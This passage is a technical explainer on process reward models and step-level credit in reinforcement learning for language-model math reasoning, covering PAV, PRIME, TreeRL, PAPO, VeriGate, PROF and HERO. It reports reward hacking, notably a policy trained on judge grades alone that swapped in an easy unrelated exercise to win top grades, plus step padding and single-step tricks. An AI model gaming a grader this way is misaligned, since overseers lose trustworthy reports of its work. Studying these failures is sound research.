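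The steps that help the prover must also be roughly the ones that help the policy. A prover that is good at geometry might reward a geometric opening even if the policy can't finish the solution from there. But the prover doesn't have to be the better model. In the search experiments, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter policy more than the 27-billion-parameter prover did.

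### The combined objective and its results

PAV training adds the progress of every step to the outcome reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{correct}(y)\big]+\alpha\sum_k\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\mu}_k\big]$$

The policy update weights step k by Q_k + αA_k^μ, where Q_k is the policy's own chance of success after that step. Each step is credited only with its own progress. If it were also credited with the progress of later steps, its total progress credit would be correct(y) − q_{k−1}, because the middle terms cancel as in potential-based shaping. Since q_{k−1} is fixed before the policy writes step k, this would just scale up the outcome reward.

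The same thing happens if the policy serves as its own prover. The weight becomes (1 + α)Q_k − αQ_{k−1}. The second term doesn't depend on the step the policy chooses, so on average the update is the same as in outcome-only training with a larger step size.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. PAV training raised accuracy over the starting models by 11% and 15%. In both cases, accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome-only training, and PAV training reached the same accuracy as outcome-only training about six times faster. (The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures of over 6% and five to six times.) The 2-billion-parameter model, before reinforcement learning, was the best prover for both policies. The policies soon outperformed it, but the gains lasted even though the PAV stayed fixed.

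The speed-up doesn't count the compute used for labelling. The team sampled 20 continuations for each partial solution and collected over 300,000 labelled partial solutions per policy, or about six million continuations. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller model used 10,000 batches of 32, or 320,000 responses. Continuations are shorter than full responses, and a developer can reuse a PAV across runs, but a single run wouldn't save as much compute as the labelling used.

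In 2024, this was one of the first large gains from step rewards in reinforcement learning. Earlier automatically labelled PRMs had added only 1–2%. Later work makes the gain look less general. DeepSeek-R1 reached far higher scores without a PRM, and the PRIME paper noted in 2025 that leading models still relied mainly on outcome rewards. Setlur's experiments used small models and capped responses at 512 tokens, so they don't show how a PAV would handle the much longer traces of a model like R1.

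Outcome training also provides some step-level information, even though each response receives only a single reward. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to training with a PRM based on sampled continuations. In the mask problem, for example, suppose three of four responses begin with the same correct first step. Two of the three succeed, and the fourth response fails. The three responses serve as continuations from the shared step, and their success rate is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the whole group. The step's average advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. This estimate is rough and exists only where responses overlap, but GRPO produces it without extra computation. Sullivan and Koller also correct a flaw in how GRPO weights these implicit steps, and report better results with almost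 no extra computation.

### PRIME: token rewards from right and wrong answers

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PRIME. It trains a reward model only on whether whole responses are right or wrong, then uses the model to compute a reward for every token, without sampling continuations. PRIME builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024).

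The reward model is itself a language model, π_φ. Its score for a response compares how likely the response is under π_φ and under a fixed reference model:

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Each term in the sum is one token's reward. The formula resembles a KL penalty, but the policy doesn't appear in it.

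Training treats σ(r_φ) = 1/(1 + e^{−r_φ}) as the predicted probability that the response is correct. The loss is −log σ(r_φ) for a correct response and −log(1 − σ(r_φ)) for a wrong one, so π_φ learns to assign correct responses a higher probability than the reference does, and wrong ones a lower probability. Cui and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that value, a token that is twice as likely under π_φ as under the reference receives a reward of 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035. A predicted 90% chance of correctness requires a total score of 2.2 for the response. Over 1,000 tokens, the model can reach that score by raising each token's probability by an average of about 4.5% relative to the reference, with the increases either spread across the response or concentrated in a few places.

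The sum over the first t tokens has an exact meaning, which follows from the definition:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t})}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(r_\phi(y)/\beta)\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

The right-hand side averages over every way the reference model could continue from that point, so PRIME gets a summary of possible continuations without generating any. But the average uses the reward model's scores instead of checked answers, and the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring continuations.

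### Updating the reward model alongside the policy

The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token reward is zero at first. In each round, the policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems, and an answer checker grades them. PRIME keeps the problems of medium difficulty and uses their graded responses to update both the reward model and the policy. The reward model needs no labels beyond those that outcome training already collects.

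PRIME computes the process and outcome advantages separately, then adds them:

$$A_{i,t}=\sum_{s\ge t}\gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_{i,s})-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\bar r_j\Big]+r_o(y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_o(y_j)$$

Here r_o is the outcome reward, K is the number of responses, r̄_j is the average token reward in response j, and γ is the discount factor. The baseline in each part comes from the other responses to the same problem. If two of four answers are right, the outcome part is 1 − 1/3 = +0.67 for a right answer and 0 − 2/3 = −0.67 for a wrong one. If the process rewards from one token of a right answer onward total −0.2 after subtracting the baseline, that token gets 0.67 − 0.2 = +0.47. Another token in the same response might get +0.8.

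These differences between tokens mainly change how noisy the updates are. With γ = 1, the token rewards from t onwards add up to r_φ(y) minus the total for the tokens before t. That earlier total is fixed before the policy writes token t, so it doesn't change the average update. Apart from a length effect of the baseline, PRIME therefore trains on average against the answer check plus a constantly updated ORM's score for the whole response.

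Cui and colleagues also used the reward model's running total only as a baseline, without rewarding the policy for the final score. This did much worse than full PRIME, so noise reduction alone doesn't explain the gain. The result is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that adding an ORM to an answer check didn't help.

### What PRIME gained

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on mathematics and code. The fine-tuned starting model averaged 28.8% across seven benchmarks. PRIME averaged 41.0% after 240 steps and 43.9% after 592. The paper reports an average of 36.9% for the outcome-only run at 240 steps, but the seven scores it lists for that run average 38.1%, which reduces PRIME's lead from 4.1 points to 2.9. Both runs scored 20.0% on AIME 2024, and they differed most on MATH-500, by five points.

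PRIME reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% as many steps and finished with a reward 6.9% higher. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds, compared with 531), mostly because of the reward model's update, but PRIME was still about twice as fast overall. It also improved GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method.

To test whether continuous updates helped, Cui and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 500,000 extra responses before reinforcement learning began. One run froze this model and another kept updating it. The frozen model was good at telling right responses from wrong ones at first, but got steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated model improved, and the policy trained with it scored higher. The best results came from a reward model with no prior training. The researchers suggest that it suited the policy's responses because it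 had learned only from them.

Setlur's frozen PAV didn't show the same decline, but the two experiments differ in models, response lengths and kinds of reward. PRIME's result is good evidence against freezing this kind of reward model, but it doesn't prove that every frozen verifier fails.

Later papers question how reliable the token rewards are. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total reward for a finished response, while PRIME also uses the totals for unfinished ones. Many sets of token rewards give the same total, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that credit goes to the right tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) says, citing a theoretical analysis, that such rewards often generalise poorly beyond their training data. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*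 (2025), PRIME applies only to tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes, but Cui and colleagues rewarded code by the share of tests it passed.

### Sampling continuations during training

Other methods sample continuations from the current policy as it trains. They don't need a reward model, which could become outdated or have mistakes for the policy to exploit. TreeRL (2025) samples complete responses, then returns to selected points in them and samples new endings. This produces a tree in which the value V of each point is the share of endings below it that are correct.

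TreeRL compares a point's value with that of the question and that of the previous branching point, then divides by the square root of the number of endings:

$$\hat A=\frac{(V-V_{\text{question}})+(V-V_{\text{previous}})}{\sqrt{L}}$$

Suppose three of the five endings below a point are correct, so V = 0.6, while the previous point has a value of 0.3 and the question has a value of 0.2. The point's value is 0.4 higher than the question's and 0.3 higher than the previous point's, so the advantage is (0.4 + 0.3)/√5, or about 0.31. The 0.3 term is progress as Setlur et al. define it, with the policy used as its own prover. By their argument, that term adds no new direction to the average update, so any benefit would have to come from less noise or better samples.

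In *Attention as a Compass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built on TreeRL with AttnRL, a method that aims to choose better places to branch. TreeRL branches where the policy is most uncertain about the next token. AttnRL instead uses attention scores, which measure how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token as it writes. It finds the 20% of steps that later text draws on most, many of which contain planning or checking, and branches at the two earliest. Blocking attention to one of these high-attention steps reduced accuracy on AIME problems more than blocking attention to another step.

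AttnRL also draws more samples for hard problems, skips many easy problems, and samples endings for one batch while starting the next. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two models distilled from R1. It also shows the smaller model's training time relative to GRPO.

| Method | Training steps | Relative time | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
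| Before training | – | – | 49.7% | 66.0% |
| GRPO | 800 | 1.00 | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| TreeRL | 800 | 1.25 | 55.1% | 66.9% |
| AttnRL | 500 | 1.16 | 57.2% | 68.7% |

TreeRL took 25% longer than GRPO and scored 0.1 points higher on the smaller model. Step values alone added almost nothing there. Changing only the branching points raised the score to 56.3%, and the sampling changes accounted for the rest of AttnRL's gain. Each AttnRL step took nearly twice as long as a GRPO step, but the run needed fewer steps.

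### What the extra sampling buys

Cui and colleagues estimate that methods based on continuations need about ten times as many samples as ordinary outcome training. AttnRL limits this sampling by branching at only a few points, so most steps have no value of their own.

Using fewer continuations makes each estimate less reliable. With 20 continuations before a step and 20 after it, the estimate of a true rise in success probability from 0.3 to 0.6 has a standard error of 0.15, half the rise itself. A PAV can smooth out some of this noise by learning from many steps, but it can also learn the noise. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) recommends training on the number of successes out of N, so that the model doesn't treat a small sample's success rate as the true probability.

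A developer who has the reference answer can score steps without sampling continuations, by measuring the probability the policy assigns to that answer after each step. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a step only if it raises the answer's average log-probability above its previous highest value, and the reward is the amount above that value. If the values are −2.0 for the question and then −1.2, −1.5 and −0.4, the three steps receive 0.8, 0 and 0.8. A policy can't gain extra reward by lowering the probability and raising it again. Scoring each step takes one pass over a short answer.

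Their full method scored 2.2 to 11 points higher than GRPO on all eight datasets they trained on. Each comparison used a single run, and the method also trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses, so the step reward may not account for the whole gain. The reward also has a weakness, because a step that guesses the reference answer can raise that answer's probability as much as a sound derivation does.

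### Useful steps and valid steps

A step can raise the chance of a correct final answer without being valid. Suppose a prover solves the mask problem 90% of the time after the correct first step, which finds six masks a day. The second step contains the false statement "there are 2 days in a day" but gives the correct answer, twelve. The prover then only has to repeat that answer, so its success rate rises to 100% and the false step earns +0.1, the same as a correct second step would. PRIME's reward model would also reward the false sentence if it appeared mostly in correct responses.

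A correct step can also earn a negative reward. For example, a correct substitution might lead to algebra that the prover usually gets wrong, so the prover's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the step earns −0.3. *SCAN* (2025) objects that labels from sampled continuations measure whether a particular model can finish from a step, not whether the step is correct. *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (2024) states the assumption behind such labels, that a step is probably correct if continuations from it often succeed.

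Setlur and colleagues accept the distinction between correct and useful steps, and prefer to reward usefulness. They argue that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer, so a reward for correctness could discourage useful exploration. Cui and colleagues add that a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise argues for judging PRMs by their effect on the policy they train. This position is reasonable if the goal is a higher score, but less convincing if people will read the trace or rely on its argument. The main results for PAVs and PRIME are final-answer scores, not measures like Uesato's trace error.

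Despite this objection, these rewards still add some information. Continuations can show where a failed solution went wrong, which the grade for that one response can't. Reaching the right answer and reasoning validly also tend to go together in some subjects, such as school arithmetic, where the scores from Uesato's outcome-trained reward model mostly matched human judgements of the steps.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve its reward model. Those labels also came from continuations and final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether judgements of each step's validity would help.

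*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines sampled continuations with a language model that judges the steps. If the judge detects the mistake in "2 days in a day", it can reject that step even when every continuation reaches twelve.

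## Using reasoning grades only where the answer check allows

A judge that catches "there are 2 days in a day" still makes mistakes elsewhere, and a policy trained on its grades can learn to exploit them. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 limit this risk by using the answer check to restrict the process signal. PAPO grades reasoning only in responses with correct answers, while VeriGate uses step scores only when every response to a problem is wrong. Both are forms of gating, in which one signal determines whether training uses another. PROF uses step scores to choose training samples. HERO uses a reward model to rank responses, but only against others that the answer check marked the same way.

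### When every response earns the same reward

PAPO and VeriGate both address GRPO's loss of signal in groups whose responses are all right or all wrong. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, calculate how often this happens. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p and writes G independent responses. All of them are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

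$$P(\text{no signal})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If the policy solves a problem half the time, a group of eight responses almost always contains both right and wrong answers. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, all eight responses are wrong in 66% of groups, and if it solves it 95% of the time, all eight are right just as often. With 16 responses per group, 44% of groups at either of these solve rates still provide no signal.

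The loss can be large on hard problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned no reward on 41.7% of the problems in MATH and 79.2% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. One pass of GRPO over the data reduced these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with an answer check alone, and the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, peaked at 46.3% after 750 steps and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090.

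### PAPO: grading only correct answers

PAPO adds a grade for the reasoning as a whole. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, assigns this grade based on the problem, a reference solution and the policy's response. The grade is 1 for completely correct reasoning, 0.5 for generally correct reasoning with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for reasoning with fatal errors.

Training uses these grades only for responses that pass the answer check. PAPO first computes GRPO's usual advantage from the outcome rewards of the whole group:

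$$A^{o}_i=\frac{o_i-\bar o}{s_o}$$

It then computes a process advantage over the set C of correct responses:

$$A^{g}_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{g_i-\bar g_C}{s_C}&\text{for a correct response, when }C\text{ has at least two members}\\[2ex]0&\text{in all other cases}\end{cases}$$

and adds the two:

$$A_i=A^{o}_i+A^{g}_i$$

Here o is the outcome reward and g is the grade. A bar marks a mean, and s is a standard deviation, with a small minimum to prevent division by zero.

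The four responses to the mask problem have outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the judge gives the flawless solution 1 and the one with "2 days in a day" 0.5, these two grades average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the process advantages are +1 and −1. A simpler scheme multiplies the outcome rewards by the grades, giving 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and then normalises once.

| Response | Outcome advantage | Process advantage | PAPO total | Product of rewards |
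|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1.51 |
| Right, with "2 days in a day" | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong at the second step | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong from the start | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 |

The product still reinforces the nonsensical step, though less than outcome training does. PAPO neither reinforces nor discourages the solution containing that step, and it reinforces the flawless solution twice as strongly as outcome training does.

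Normalising the grades separately removes their scale, the same problem that GRPO has with R1's language reward. Two correct responses get +1 and −1 whether their grades are 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.99. In larger groups, a single low grade can be penalised heavily. If all eight responses are correct and the judge gives seven of them 1 and the eighth 0.5 for skipping a detail, the seven receive +0.38 each and the eighth −2.65. A wrong answer receives only −1 in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

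With the eight responses per problem that Tan and colleagues used, the formulas still rank every correct response above every wrong one in the same group. That isn't guaranteed in larger groups. If eight of 16 responses are correct and only one of those eight has a low grade, its total is 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while the wrong responses get −1. Training would then discourage a correct answer with a small flaw more strongly than a wrong answer. A developer who uses larger groups would need to reduce the weight of the process advantage to keep every correct response ranked above the wrong ones.

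### The collapse under grades alone

Tan and colleagues also trained the same model on the judge's grades without an answer check. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Responses then grew much longer, and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the average grade climbed to the maximum of 1.0.

The team looked at what the collapsed model wrote. In three attempts to find all positive integers n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1, the model began sensibly, worked for about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, and then switched to an unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors. It solved the same exercise each time and gave that exercise's answer, 2, as its final answer, though the correct answer to the original problem is 1.

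The policy had apparently learned that it could get a high grade by neatly solving an easy problem instead of the one it was given. Giving the judge a reference solution hadn't prevented this. PAPO prevents it in most cases, because a response with the wrong final answer never receives a positive process advantage.

### What PAPO gained

| Training signal for Qwen2.5-7B | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|
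| Answer check only | 46.3% |
| Answer reward multiplied by grade | 46.7% |
| PAPO, but with grades normalised over all responses | 49.6% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

These figures are the best scores during each run. PAPO's lead was larger at the end of training, when the score for answer-only training had fallen to 43.0%. PAPO also kept the share of responses with zero advantage at about 44%.

Tan and colleagues say that multiplying the reward by the grade fails partly because all-correct groups with similar grades still produce almost no advantage. Their formulas don't support this explanation. When every answer is correct, the product is just the grade, and GRPO normalises it into the same advantages that PAPO would compute. The two methods differ only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. There, the product gives a correct answer with a grade of 0 the same reward as a wrong answer,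 and the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks the differences in advantage among the correct ones.

PAPO's gain seems to depend on what the judge measures. In separate runs, the team replaced the grades with random numbers but kept the rest of the method. This still gave all-correct groups a nonzero advantage, but accuracy peaked at 42.4% and ended at 37.4%, compared with 45.0% and 43.0% for answer-only training. Replacing the grades with response length gave a peak of 47.0%, then a decline to 40.5%. PAPO peaked at 50.0% and ended at 49.7%. A nonzero advantage therefore doesn't help by itself, and it makes training worse if it carries no information about quality.

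The judge also agreed well with people. Three annotators graded 500 responses by the untrained model to problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Among the responses with correct answers, the annotators' majority grade matched the judge's 94.6% of the time. They gave about 72% of these responses the top grade of 1, so a judge that always awarded 1 would have matched them about that often. This test can't show whether the judge would still agree with people after a policy has trained against it.

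Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO beat its baseline in 28 of 30 comparisons, although four of the models belong to the Qwen family. The gains extended to programming, which the training problems didn't cover. PAPO models also checked their work more often. On OlympiadBench problems that both 7B models solved, 47.7% of the PAPO model's responses contained an explicit check, compared with 22.7% of the answer-only model's.

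PAPO gets more information than its baseline in this comparison, because its judge is larger than the policy and reads full reference solutions. OlympiadBench accuracy rose further, to 54.7%, when the team replaced GPT-OSS-20B with the 120-billion-parameter version and switched to five grade levels. The team made both changes at once, so the gain may not come from the larger judge alone.

### VeriGate: scoring steps only when every answer is wrong

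VeriGate uses a PRM only when the answer check rejects every response in a group. It leaves GRPO unchanged when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and it skips all-correct groups, which Agrawal and colleagues regard as already solved.

Each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same response. If r_{i,k} is the PRM's score for step k of response i, and the response has S_i steps, the credit for step j is

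$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i}r_{i,k}$$

VeriGate then takes each step's credit, subtracts the average credit of all steps in the group, and divides by the standard deviation of those credits. The result is the advantage for every token in that step.

Suppose two wrong responses have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1. The credits are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 for the first response and 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 for the second. The average of all six credits is 0.65, and their standard deviation is 0.59.

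| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response with the better start | +1.94 | +0.42 | −0.93 |
| Other response | +0.08 | −0.59 | −0.93 |

Training reinforces the promising opening even though neither response reached the right answer.

Apart from the centring and rescaling, this credit rule is the sum of step scores that collapsed in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and it still favours padding. Suppose the two responses from the earlier example, one with ten padded steps at 0.9 and one with three good steps at 0.95, both end in wrong answers. The padded response's credits run from 9.0 down to 0.9, and the short one's are 2.85, 1.9 and 0.95. The average of all 13 credits is 4.25, so the first six padded steps get positive advantages while all three good steps get negative ones.

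Agrawal and colleagues give a proof that VeriGate resists one kind of reward hacking. If a change in the policy's style multiplies every credit in a group by the same positive number and adds the same constant, the advantages don't change. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier.

The invariance proof covers the accumulated credits, not the PRM's raw scores. If a stock phrase raises the score of every step by 0.1, it adds 1.0 to the first credit in a ten-step response but only 0.3 in a three-step response, which shifts the advantages in favour of the longer response. Standard GRPO has the same invariance for rewards given to whole responses, so the proof doesn't distinguish VeriGate from methods that combine the step scores into one reward. VeriGate's main protection is that it doesn't use the PRM when a group contains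 at least one correct answer.

### VeriGate's results

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy across the paper's six benchmarks.

| Training signal for the 1.5B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, in all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |
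| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without adding later scores | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The most important part of VeriGate is its gate, which restricts reasoning grades to groups of responses whose answers are all wrong. When training multiplied each response's step scores into a single reward and used it everywhere, the model lost more than half its accuracy. Using that reward only in all-wrong groups worked slightly better than answer-only training. Without the gate, VeriGate's own credit rule did worse than the answer check alone. Adding later scores to each step's credit accounts for 2.5 points, even though it gives the model an incentive to pad its responses.

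The paper's summary gives improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. Those figures match the average of the relative gains on each benchmark, which heavily weights benchmarks with low scores. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one (from 42.0% to 43.6%). Most of the larger model's 12% comes from solving one more AIME problem, three out of 30 instead of two, which raised its score on that benchmark from 6.67% to 10%.

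More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from AMC, another small contest benchmark. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses no process signal, averaged 26.6% and beat VeriGate on the other five benchmarks taken together. The evidence that the gate helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that VeriGate beats a well-tuned outcome method.

The team also trained the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH problems that had produced all-wrong groups after a pass of GRPO. Average accuracy was 14.9% with the answer check alone and 24.7% with VeriGate. Reinforcing better wrong attempts seems to have preserved or improved the model's general ability when it trained on such data. But the model solved few of the hard problems, with an average outcome reward of only 0.016 for VeriGate and 0.017 for the product of step scores.

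A second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which wasn't used in training, gave some evidence of better reasoning on those problems. VeriGate's responses scored 0.20 on the training PRM and 0.14 on Math-Shepherd, while the product method's scored 0.51 and 0.03. Training on the product had mostly taught the policy to score well on the training PRM.

### PROF: choosing samples on which the signals agree

A PRM can influence training without contributing to the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents PROF, which samples more responses than it trains on and uses a PRM to decide which to keep. In the main experiments, the policy generated eight responses to each problem and trained on four.

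PROF averages the PRM's step scores for each response, then separates the responses by whether their answers are right. It keeps similar numbers from both groups where possible, choosing the correct responses with the highest averages and the incorrect ones with the lowest. GRPO then trains on the kept responses with ordinary outcome rewards. PROF also heavily penalizes responses written as a single step or as 30 or more steps. The single-step penalty blocks the trick, learned by PURE's policies, of putting a whole solution in one step.

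A correct response that passes the filter gets the same reward whether its average PRM score was 0.7 or 0.99. This weakens the incentive to keep raising the PRM score, but a response still has to score higher than the responses it is compared with to pass. PROF also gives no signal when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, though such groups are rarer because it draws more samples. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer is 19% with four responses and 34% with eight.

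The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The blended reward adds the average step score to the outcome reward. One version of PROF uses the PRM to filter both correct and incorrect responses. The other uses it to filter only the correct responses and drops incorrect ones at random.

| Model | Answer check only | Blended reward | PROF, correct only | PROF, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
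| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Responses grew long and repetitive under the blended reward, as they had in earlier attempts to reward average step scores. PROF avoided this and beat answer-only training on all three models when it filtered only the correct responses. Filtering the incorrect ones as well lowered Llama's accuracy. The PRM that Ye and colleagues chose was trained on text from Qwen models, so it may judge Llama's mistakes less well.

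PROF needs extra computation, so the team also compared it with answer-only training that used the same estimated amount of computation, and PROF gained almost two points more. Random filtering was only slightly better than answer-only training, which suggests that the PRM's choices matter and not just the larger pool. However, when the team kept four responses but raised the number sampled from four to 16, accuracy first rose and then fell, probably because stricter selection favours responses that the PRM overrates.

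PROF is one of the few methods in this area with a direct test of the reasoning behind correct answers. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the base model's correct responses. Dropping the half of the correct responses with the lowest average PRM scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would remove about 50%, so the PRM improves on chance by only about 16 percentage points.

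After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of correct test responses from the answer-only model and 6% from the PROF model. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore came without any process signal, though the two audits may have covered different problems. (Ye and colleagues also measured how often the model could finish correctly from each step, and PROF did better, but that tests whether steps are useful rather than valid.)

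### HERO: ranking within right and wrong answers

HERO, the method introduced in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), uses a reward model in every group but uses the answer check to limit how far the model's scores can move a reward. The reward model gives each whole response a single score, and *Hybrid Reinforcement* leaves step-level rewards to future work. A developer could use the answer check to limit step scores in a similar way.

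HERO sorts a group's responses by the answer check and rescales the reward model's scores separately among the right ones and the wrong ones. The lowest score on each side becomes u = 0 and the highest u = 1. The reward is then

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}1-\beta+2\beta u&\text{if the answer passes the check}\\-\alpha+2\alpha u&\text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

On problems with easily checked answers, HERO sets α and β to 0.05. Right answers then earn between 0.95 and 1.05, and wrong ones between −0.05 and 0.05, so a high score from the reward model can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. For two right and two wrong responses, the rewards could be 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. In PAPO, the same right answers could receive +2 and 0, so HERO gives much less weight to differences in quality when a group contains both right and wrong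 answers.

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in an all-wrong group it would stretch reward differences of at most 0.1 into advantages of ordinary size, weakening the protection the narrow range offers. The division would also cancel another part of HERO, a weight that multiplies all the rewards for a problem when the reward model's scores vary widely. Without the division, the weight works as intended, but the signal in all-wrong groups stays small.

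Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. On four benchmarks of the same kind, HERO averaged 62.0%, compared with 58.3% for the answer check alone and 56.4% for the reward model alone. Weighted sums of the two signals reached at most 58.7%. HERO's lead over the answer check was larger on two benchmarks whose answers are hard to check by rule, 66.3% to 57.1%. GPT-4o graded the responses on those two.

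One argument for HERO is that answer checks also make mistakes. The team tested several on 750 responses to problems with awkward answer formats. One common rule-based check accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers and another accepted 68.4%, although both almost never accepted a wrong one. At a low threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. A group that the check marks as all wrong may therefore contain a correct response in an unexpected format, which HERO can still rank above the others, whereas PAPO would give it no grade.

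HERO's ablation results also differ from PROF's on which responses are worth scoring. Ye and colleagues found that filtering correct responses produced most of PROF's gain. Tao and colleagues found that scores among wrong responses mattered more than scores among right ones, and that using only the scores among wrong responses brought accuracy to 61.4%, close to the full method. Unrecognised correct answers can't fully explain the difference, because HERO's ablation used training problems that the answer check had handled well. A more likely reason is that HERO gets a signal from groups where every response is wrong, while PROF can only choose among responses in groups that already have a signal.

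### Which responses to grade

PAPO and VeriGate rest on opposite assumptions about where an imperfect process signal does the least harm. Among correct answers, a mistaken grade changes which correct solution the policy becomes more likely to produce. The answer check has already excluded most of the responses that could fool the judge completely, such as the vector exercise. The judge's task is also easier, because it can compare a response that reached the right answer with a reference solution. But these grades help only on problems the policy already solves at least some of the time.

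VeriGate's scores apply to problems where the policy has no success to learn from. A reliable signal would be more useful there, but it is also harder to get, because the PRM has to identify which of several failed attempts came closest without a reference solution or a correct attempt for comparison. Agrawal and colleagues found that their PRM's scores match correctness fairly well on MATH-500, less well on OlympiadBench and much less well on DAPO-MATH. VeriGate therefore uses the PRM mainly on the kind of problem where the PRM is least reliable.

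The results so far favour grading the reasoning behind correct answers. PAPO's gains are larger, and they disappeared when random numbers replaced the grades, whereas much of VeriGate's gain comes from a small number of contest problems. But PAPO's judge was also better informed because it had a reference solution, which may explain PAPO's advantage as much as the choice of responses does. A fairer test would give one judge the same reference solutions in both settings. The reference might help a judge see how far a failed attempt got before it went wrong, which is what the judge in VeriGate has to assess.

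The choice also depends on what a developer wants to improve. In the mask problem, two of the four answers are right, so VeriGate doesn't use its PRM, and the solution with "2 days in a day" keeps its full reward. A gate that uses the PRM only on failure can help a policy find more correct answers, but it can't train the policy to favor sound reasoning over unsound reasoning that reaches the same answer.

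## Grading whole proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

Methods that use an answer check to decide where reasoning grades count don't work on proof problems, which have no separate answer to check. For example, a problem might ask for a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The problem already states the conclusion, so a response can only be right or wrong in how it gets there. Because the derivation is itself the result, its grade is both an outcome signal and a process signal.

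Suppose a model tries to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. It factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers, and concludes that the product is divisible by 6 because at least one of them is even. The factorisation is right, but an even factor only guarantees divisibility by 2. The proof also needs the fact that one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, and a grader has to notice that this fact is missing.

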